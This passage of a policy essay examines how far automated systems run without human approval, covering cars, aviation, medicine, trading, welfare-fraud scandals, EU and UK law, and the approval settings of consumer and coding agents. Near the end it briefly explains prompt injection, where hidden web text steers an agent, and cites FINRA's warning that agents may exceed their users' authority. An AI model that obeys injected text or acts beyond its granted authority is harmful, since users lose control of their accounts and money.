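Russia and the United States both argue that the existing laws of war are enough, according to Al-Monitor (2026). American officials add that a fixed standard would hold back their forces against enemies who ignore it, which is a version of the racing argument. At talks in March 2026, the American officials rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports. The two phrases differ in practice, because a commander who sends a drone into a jammed area after careful planning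 may have exercised good faith and care but has no control over what the drone does there.

Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law assumes there is a person who can tell a soldier from a civilian and answer for a mistake. They also fear that the weapons will spread if two more years pass without a rule. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider talks outside the convention, which is how the mine ban began.

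The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that the talks should determine which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which states may keep but regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Ukraine's drones show how hard it will be to separate the two. If the rule depends on who chose the target, terminal guidance is lawful and a drone that searches for its own target may not be. But if the rule requires that a person be able to stop the attack until the last moment, it would also forbid terminal guidance, which armies are unlikely to give up when their drones are being jammed.

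## Cars, aircraft, medicine and finance

Regulators can make companies keep a person in charge, but they use this power differently in the four industries below. Aviation regulators want proof of safety before an airline changes anything. American regulators have mostly let trading firms and carmakers go ahead, and stepped in after something went wrong.

| | Who must approve autonomy | Who pays when it fails | What runs without a person approving each action |
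|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars (US) | Some states, by permit; the federal regulator mostly acts afterwards | The operating company | Taxis in more than a dozen cities |
| Airliners | Aviation regulators, in advance | Airlines, manufacturers and their insurers | Autopilots, with two pilots on board |
| Medicine (US) | The federal drug regulator for devices, states for prescribing | Doctors, clinics and sometimes the software company | Screening for one eye disease |
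| Share trading | Nobody, but brokers must install controls | The trading firm first | Much of the market |

### Driverless cars

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but was watching a television show on a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid conflicts with its own system.

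Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier. The investigators blamed the employee's inattention, but also Uber's poor safety culture and its failure to guard against that inattention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but the employee pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A firm might keep a human approver just to take the blame, and such an approver would prevent few accidents.

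Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis. In October 2023 another driver's car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of one of them. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits. It said one reason was that the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise then halted its driverless service across the country. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the taxi business.

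Both companies lost, but it is less clear that their rivals' speed had made them careless. Competition probably contributed, since Uber was trying to catch up with Waymo and Cruise was competing directly with Waymo in San Francisco. But lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise might have kept its permits if it had reported the dragging at once, and if so, its case gives other firms as much reason to be open with regulators as to be cautious.

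Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has grown quickly since. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* reports an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by September, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). Its remote staff can advise a car on problems such as how to get round a blocked lane, but they can't brake for it in an emergency, so these cars are fully autonomous.

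In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a comparison of its driverless cars with human drivers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. The cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Because such crashes are rare, the plausible range for that reduction was wide, from 39% to 99%. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that, according to the company's latest figures, the advantage is holding as the fleet grows.

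The comparison has several limits:

- Waymo produced it, and had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported.
- The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.
- A Waymo often has nobody inside who could get hurt.

Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, so there are fewer people in them to be hurt. Suppose that in a third of injury crashes, only people inside the car are hurt. If that car is empty half the time, a sixth of the injury crashes disappear without any improvement in the driving. That is too few to explain an 85% reduction, and empty cars can't explain why crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92% in the same study.

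Deaths are harder to compare. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. By a standard statistical rule, a fleet would have to drive three times that distance, or 240 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. Waymo currently drives 50 million miles a quarter, so that would take it over a year. When Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, it had driven only about six million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with an employee on board. The strongest evidence that its cars are safe therefore came from deploying them. Waymo limited the danger by starting with a small fleet in one suburban area.

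A large fleet can also repeat a mistake many times. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Texas. Waymo could correct every car at once, which no one can do with human drivers, but until it did, every car had the same fault.

Tesla has deployed driverless taxis with less evidence. It launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat and began removing those employees in January 2026. In July 2026 it said its cars had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo's fleet drives that far in about 17 hours, and it is far too little driving to show how often fatal crashes would happen.

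Tesla is the current test of whether careless companies lose out, and it hasn't lost out yet. In September it began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. A day later, the federal safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*). In October the regulator was also reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis, about 1,000 vehicles, were speeding in school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). After about two months, Cybercabs had been in eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). We can't tell whether eight is a lot without knowing how far the cars had driven and who caused the crashes.

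Chinese cities usually grant permits in stages, first with a safety driver at the wheel, then with one in the passenger seat, then with none in the car. Baidu's Apollo Go reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025, and Pony.ai planned to have more than 3,000 robotaxis by the end of 2026. Local governments want robotaxi companies to succeed and also decide which ones may operate, so they have a conflict of interest much like that of Utah's AI office.

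Of the four reasons for not deploying, unreliability kept drivers in these cars the longest. California's permit rules added a legal barrier, which stopped Cruise but only slowed Waymo. Fear of paying for accidents seems to have made Waymo expand gradually. But Waymo also had reason to remove the driver, whose wages are much of the cost of a taxi ride and who was no longer preventing many accidents.

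### One pilot in the cockpit

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet. On long flights, a third or fourth pilot joins them so that the crew can rest in turns. Between 2019 and 2022, the manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, according to Travel Tomorrow. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The industry calls this arrangement extended minimum-crew operations.

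EASA commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as flying with two pilots awake. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), the researchers drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. They concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", for reasons that include:

- **Incapacity.** A colleague notices that a pilot has fallen ill after about 90 seconds on average. Existing sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired.
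- **Waking up.** Grogginess can last up to 35 minutes. Most pilots in one experiment found it hard to keep to a rule that they stay out of decisions for the first 15, and in a real emergency few would wait.
- **Mistakes.** One pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected this only after the second pilot had returned.
- **The toilet.** The pilot could not leave the seat for two hours or more, and healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

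Some of the evidence was more favourable to the idea. Crews who had just ended a solo period handled an engine fire as well as other crews did, though the pilot who had been sleeping was already awake when the fire began. The manufacturers also did not give the researchers details of some of the new systems meant to replace the second pilot. The finding therefore partly reflects this missing information, and it leaves open whether the idea could work.

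EASA has since hardened its position. It had already postponed its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Goytia (2025), in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. EASA's summary of the project now says that new cockpit technology must first show a benefit on ordinary two-pilot flights. The rule-making task that began as EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* is now about "smart cockpits". By October 2025 that task was also on hold, according to EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026).

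The agency is still preparing for more automation. In September 2026 it was working towards specific requirements for AI in cockpits, according to Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). That month, by contrast, the American regulator ended a 40-year exemption that had let about 1,250 small Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot, as Comoglio (2026) reported in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*.

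This is the clearest case so far of regulators refusing a cost saving from automation, though the saving is uncertain. Airlines would gain mainly by leaving the third pilot off long flights, which would also require regulators to relax the limits on how long two pilots can be on duty. Rutten and colleagues saw no sign of such a change and expected little economic benefit without it. Some airlines evidently expect more. Transport unions joined a campaign against the proposals in December 2026 and said some airlines still backed them, according to ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, whose members know the work but also have jobs to protect, argues that automation can't make up for the missing pilot.

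Airlines kept the second pilot because the law required it, and regulators kept the law because nobody had shown that flying with one pilot worked. The law also applies to every European airline, so none loses business to another by employing two pilots, though competitive pressure could return if another large regulator allowed single-pilot flights.

The rule may not last for ever. Airliners of the 1950s often flew with five people in the cockpit. Better equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and finally the flight engineer. American pilots' unions fought to keep the flight engineer but lost in 1981, when a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new generation of airliners safely.

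Aviation regulators have also failed to stop dangerous automation. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus, it added software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and it left the software out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed pressure to keep up with Airbus, and found that the American regulator had delegated too much of its checking to Boeing. The 737 MAX is better evidence that a race can erode safety than Uber's crash or Cruise's. Boeing lost more than $20 billion but stayed in business, partly because it had only one large competitor.

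### Diagnosis and prescribing

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical device that could give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. A camera photographs the retina of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks the image for damage to the blood vessels. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to be tested again in a year.

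The company had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics. The device detected 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others. If 200 of every 1,000 patients had disease that severe, it would miss about 25 of them and unnecessarily send 84 others to a specialist. Those errors matter, but many diabetic patients never get their eyes tested. The company also carried malpractice insurance and accepted responsibility for the device's mistakes.

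In this case autonomy followed evidence, because the law required a trial. The device did one narrow task, and the company agreed to pay for errors. Clinics were still slow to use it. Researchers found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of test in a large set of American insurance records from 2018 to mid-2023. This was non-adoption, since no one was holding back because of danger by then. Clinics had to buy a camera, train staff and find out whether insurers would pay.

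Utah waived its rules for a trial of Doctronic's prescription agent in order to collect evidence, instead of requiring the evidence first. The safeguards include barring the agent from changing a treatment or renewing a controlled substance. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

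The agreement rate between the agent and its reviewers is higher when second opinions are counted. If a reviewing doctor questioned a recommended renewal, a second doctor looked at the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one doctor approved 97% of all the agent's recommended renewals. For every 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor would approve. In the second phase, when doctors check only a tenth of cases, about 20 of those 22 would go through without a doctor seeing them.

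Most of those errors may be harmless, since at three months the company had rated every disagreement as a minor-to-moderate risk or less. But the reviewers work for Doctronic, and the sample was small. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after doctors judged some refusals too cautious. That would help patients who are wrongly refused, but the earlier results would no longer describe the agent in use. The state has begun its own review and has since added outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

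Utah went further in October, when it let Nolla Health use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by doctors, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Two months earlier, doctors were still checking every one of Doctronic's renewals, which are an easier task. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which would pay for two minutes of a doctor's time at $150 an hour. The company therefore has a strong reason to reduce review as soon as the state lets it.

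The FDA could in principle intervene in the Utah trial, because the state can waive only its own laws. Federal law doesn't regulate software that advises a clinician as a medical device if the clinician can independently check the reasons for the advice. An agent that prescribes with no clinician involved doesn't fit that exemption. But the FDA has not stopped the trial, and the federal health department's research agency, ARPA-H, is funding agents to manage heart disease. Devices like IDx-DR go through a demanding federal process, while Utah's trial proceeds outside it. So far, doctors remain involved in Utah because the terms of the waiver require it. Those terms are a legal barrier, and they are based on doubts about reliability.

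### Automated trading

Financial firms automated decisions much earlier. Trading programs choose what to buy, at what price and when, and complete the trade in a fraction of a millisecond. People set the strategy and can switch the program off, but they cannot stop a particular trade.

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, installed new code on its servers but missed one of the eight. That server still held an old program, which a reused setting switched on. The program kept sending orders because it no longer registered that they had gone through. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

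People were monitoring the system and able to intervene throughout. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but no one acted on them. When engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse. Knight had been hurrying to join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that morning, about a month after regulators approved it. Investors rescued the company within days, and a competitor soon took it over.

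Knight clearly lost by being careless, and it paid for nearly all the harm itself. The regulator fined it only $12 million. Other firms responded by adding controls. They did not put people back in charge of trades, because a firm that waited for human approval would miss most of them. A 2010 rule already required brokers to block orders above preset limits before they reach an exchange, and Knight was the first firm penalized under it. European rules require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their open orders.

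Exchanges also stop trading when prices move too fast. Regulators tightened these halts after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9% and largely recovered within the hour. Trading in a large company's shares now stops for five minutes if their price moves more than 5% from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds. A 7% fall in the whole market stops all trading for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. Because the halts respond only to prices, a firm like Knight could still ruin itself without triggering them in most of the shares it traded.

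None of the four reasons kept people in the loop in trading. Firms let programs trade autonomously well before there was evidence that this was safe, and regulators added the controls after accidents. This order was workable because traders lose money when a program fails, exchanges can sometimes cancel bad trades, and a market, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop for five minutes without much harm while people work out what went wrong.

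Supervisors have begun to apply the same approach to AI agents, which can take on a wider range of tasks than trading programs. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and take so many steps that no one can reconstruct a decision afterwards. It suggested that firms restrict what agents can access and consider where to keep a person in the loop, but it made no new rule. In January 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI, including agents that act for customers, could change retail finance. For now, both regulators largely let firms decide when a person must approve an agent's actions.

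### How much proof is possible

Whether EASA or another regulator demands proof in advance, the evidence required depends on how rare accidents are. Airlines had seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, according to their trade association. By the statistical rule used above for cars, they would need about 17 million one-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show that one pilot was no more dangerous than two. No regulator would permit that many flights just to find out. The case for one pilot has to rest on simulators and on equipment tested with two pilots aboard, so EASA can refuse to allow it for a long time without anyone proving the agency wrong.

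Prescribing errors are much more common than air crashes, so a regulator can measure them while doctors are still checking every case. If the acceptable rate of harmful errors were one in 10,000, about 30,000 renewals without a harmful error would be enough to show that the system probably met that standard. The 250 patients in the first stage of Utah's plan are far too few. If each had one renewal and there were no harmful errors, the results would show only that the error rate was probably below 1.2%, or 120 in 10,000.

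## Governments that automated decisions about people

Welfare offices have no competitors, so they have no competitive reason to take people out of their decisions. Yet in the 2010s Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands each automated part of the search for people who had received too much in benefits, and each wrongly accused thousands of people. None used anything like a modern AI agent, and Australia's software did little more than simple division. But courts and official inquiries later obtained many of the internal documents, so we know more about these governments' reasons for going ahead than about most companies' reasons.

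### Robodebt

Australia calculates income support each fortnight and pays less to people who earned money in that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find recipients who had under-reported their earnings. Its software took the income an employer had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and averaged it across the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the income a recipient had declared for a fortnight, the recipient had to show that it was wrong or repay the calculated overpayment.

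Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income for the other half. The software would average their earnings to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they would seem to have hidden income in the 13 fortnights when they had none.

Before Robodebt, staff compared the same records but treated a mismatch as a reason to open the file and contact the employer. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. Robodebt's planners wanted to cover 866,857 mismatches from three tax years, roughly 14 times as many per tax year, with as little staff time as possible. According to the royal commission's overview of its investigation, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

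The government had legal advice against averaging before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging might conflict with the law, which counts what a person actually earned each fortnight. In February 2015, the minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and said no legislation was necessary. The commission described officials as eager to help ministers find savings. Officials expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

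By January 2017 the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but officials gave the office a false explanation of the 2014 advice, and ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal rejected debts based on averaging. The department corrected those debts but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had the opinion finalised.

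The government ended Robodebt in November 2019, five years after the first legal warning. By then, two recipients had gone to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

By then the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government promised refunds in 2020 and paid A$112 million under a settlement in 2021. It will pay up to A$548.5 million more under a second settlement, which the court approved in June 2026. Some of those payments are expected to start only in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The scheme lost a great deal of money, but most of the compensation fell due after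 the government that introduced it had left office.

Establishing what officials knew took almost as long. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judge who approved the first settlement saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission then obtained many documents that the claimants had never seen, and in 2023 it reported "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people, including Morrison. The anti-corruption commission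 referred nobody for prosecution because the key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The state wanted to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). If a claimant's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant did not reply, MiDAS could treat that as fraud, and the claimant then owed the benefits they had received plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

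The 93% error rate that many accounts give for MiDAS covers only some of its cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud in under two years. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the state first reviewed the 22,427 cases that the computer had decided without human involvement. It then turned to cases in which staff had played some part, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave results for about half of those. The last row of the table comes from WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

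| What the state reviewed | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer decided alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Staff had some part (results by May 2017) | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final total, August 2017 | More than 62,000 | About 70% |

A reversal meant that the case was not fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. Staff involvement seems to have reduced errors, unless staff handled different kinds of case, but nearly half of the findings they helped make were still wrong. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a claimant's wages over a quarter, much the same shortcut as Robodebt's.

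No inquiry has examined Michigan's files as thoroughly as the Australian commission examined Australia's, so it is harder to say what Michigan's officials knew. But they could have seen signs of trouble in their own appeals. The state auditor reported in 2016 that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified people in 2014, so many could not appeal in time.

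The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months. Claimants had sued a few months earlier. But John Philo, a lawyer at the Sugar Law Center, said in 2016 that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically (Michigan Public, 2016). Michigan refunded $20.8 million and later agreed to a $20 million settlement. The victims waited almost nine years for that settlement.

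### Dutch officials and the risk model

Dutch parents suffered even though a person made the decisions about their childcare benefits. The Dutch tax authority pays part of the cost of childcare, and from 2013 it used a model trained on earlier applications to predict which new ones were likely to be incorrect. Officials checked the selected applications by hand and could ask parents for more documents, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority later judged discriminatory.

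The manual checks gave parents little protection because the rules were harsh. If officials found an error, they could cancel the allowance for the whole year. Parents who received €10,000 but paid €100 less than their required €1,000 contribution might then owe the state the full €10,000. Officials who suspected malice or gross negligence also denied parents a repayment plan suited to their income, and some families faced the forced sale of their homes. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a file, so they could not easily judge whether the reason was sound.

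Officials also had a financial reason to find errors. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks on the condition that it recouped this sum every year by cutting incorrect payments. Its managers worked on that basis until 2019.

The model's contribution to the harm is hard to measure. The inquiry's remit did not include risk profiles. A special anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies suspected of fraud. The government later told parliament that the model's scores also played a part in some of that team's investigations, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. But the repayment rules would have ruined many families even without the software.

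Here too, the government was warned early. In 2004 its legal advisers recommended a clause allowing exceptions for hardship. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits office had to run like a machine. In August 2013, officials in the social affairs ministry called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. Ministers later testified that they had not understood how many people it affected. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

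The Dutch cabinet resigned over the child benefits scandal in January 2021. The authorities had labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, and the government promised each family at least €30,000, according to Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021). A second inquiry found that digitisation and budget cuts had also reduced help for people who struggled with forms, NL Times reported in 2024.

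### Automation without a rival

Budget pressure pushed these governments to deploy, as pressure from a rival does in the racing models. Ministers could count the savings as soon as they approved a scheme, while the cost of its mistakes appeared years later, if at all. The government's share of the harm, *s* in the earlier liability formula, was close to zero at first because most of the people harmed had little money, no lawyer and no clear explanation of what they supposedly owed.

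The lack of competition probably made things worse. A bank that falsely accused hundreds of thousands of customers would lose many of them to other banks, but someone on income support can't switch to another welfare office. An agreement between rivals can remedy a race to deploy, but it would not have helped these people. Outside scrutiny, especially from courts, did help, but it was slow.

These three cases can't show how often governments ignore such warnings, because only failures lead to inquiries and lawsuits. Tax offices calculate millions of bills automatically without a scandal, and an official who drops a plan on legal advice rarely makes the news.

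A modern AI agent might have avoided some of the errors by asking for payslips, noticing irregular work and leaving doubtful cases to staff. But the Dutch repayment rules would have been just as harsh. Agents that can read messy files also let governments automate many decisions that older software couldn't handle.

### The right to a human decision

European law has long limited fully automated decisions about people. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that the person explicitly consents to, that a contract requires, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because they can often pass the law they need.

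Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018, more than a year before the Dutch tax authority stopped using its model. It did little to help parents because the model only selected files, and an official then made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how the agency had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation.

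The ruling leaves open how much influence is too much. After the SCHUFA case, the Dutch state's lawyer advised that using automated risk scoring to select people for checks probably can count as an automated decision, according to Officiële bekendmakingen. If so, the tax authority needs a specific law to do it. In practice, the Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that "very little has changed" since the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

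The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. It classes AI as high-risk if it is used to grant, reduce or reclaim public benefits, or in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias in themselves, override the output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

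The act doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene. It probably would not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The Dutch model, which learned from examples, would probably have counted as AI.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards before the duties took effect. The original act had already given public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

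Britain kept its own version of Article 22 when it left the EU and later loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 keeps the strict rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. For most other decisions, an organisation may let software decide alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and ask for a person to step in. These rules do not apply to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", but a signature alone should not count as such involvement.

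Under the British rules, the person affected has to object before anyone looks at the case. That protection can be weak, because many people may never respond. In Robodebt's pilots, only about 40% of the people who received letters made contact.

| Rule | Change in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU oversight duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Start moved from August 2026 to December 2027 | Looser for now |
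| The same duties for AI built into products such as medical devices | Start moved from August 2027 to August 2028 | Looser for now |
| EU list of banned AI uses | Sexual images of people without consent, and child abuse material, added from December | Tighter |
| British limits on solely automated decisions | The 2025 loosening took effect in February | Looser |

Every change in the table that affects human control over decisions either loosened or delayed that control. The new EU bans are not an exception, because they concern what AI may produce.

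Governments still leave few final decisions about people to AI agents, at least openly. The later phases of Utah's Doctronic trial would be an exception. A 2017 German law lets agencies fully automate a decision only if a statute permits it and the case requires no discretion, which excludes most of the judgments for which an AI agent would be useful.

In January 2026 the American health programme Medicare began a six-state trial in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. Only a clinician may refuse a request. But the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to find fault with requests, as the €25 million target did for Dutch officials.

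## How much freedom general-purpose AI agents are given

Doctronic's agent only renews prescriptions, and Utah decided in advance when a doctor must approve its work. General-purpose agents can do much of what a person does at a computer, from answering email to rewriting a company's software. Their makers set the default rules for when a person must approve an action, but customers can change many of these rules, so one employee may be able to remove human approval by changing a setting.

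### What agents may do without asking

OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app, for example by watching for apartment listings that fit a budget. Users choose what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. A dot can also fill in saved website logins and, in the United States, pay at a checkout, Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. The user must approve every purchase.

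Once a user approves a login, a ChatGPT dot can take many actions in the account, because it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The password manager 1Password hides the password from the AI model, but this doesn't limit what the dot can do inside the account. A web page might also contain hidden text that the model follows as if its user had written it, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI says its protections reduce this risk but do not remove it.

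Muse, Meta's rival agent, launched in September and works in a similar way. According to PPC Land, it needs approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and users can let it read email without letting it send any. Permission can cover a single transaction or a set period, and once a user has authorised a low-risk task, Muse carries it out without asking again. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives wanted to avoid approval fatigue.

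In companies, an administrator can decide for everyone when an agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu* (2026) describes settings under which ChatGPT asks before every use of a connected app, before any change, or only before "important actions". The last setting is the default, and it lets ChatGPT read from the apps freely but requires approval for actions that could have significant effects elsewhere, expose sensitive information or be hard to undo.

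Requiring approval slows down an agent that works around the clock. ChatGPT can start a task when an email arrives, but any action that requires approval waits until the user reviews it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). If the email arrives at 2 a.m. and the user wakes at 7, a two-minute task that needs approval is delayed by five hours.

Coding agents have gone furthest in removing such delays. Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. OpenAI's Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where mistakes do little damage, and must request permission to act outside it. A setting called Auto-review has a second AI agent judge those requests instead of the user, based on what the user wanted and how much harm the action might do. OpenAI explains that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few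 minutes" to wait for authorisation, a burden represented by *w* in the earlier inequality.

Consumer agents can now do more too, but so far they have left spending decisions to people. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that companies had not released agents that bought things on their own. OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent it released later that year to ask before making purchases and to refuse high-risk tasks such as banking, according to Sherwood News. The agents Dots and Muse now compete for the same customers, and both still ask before they buy.

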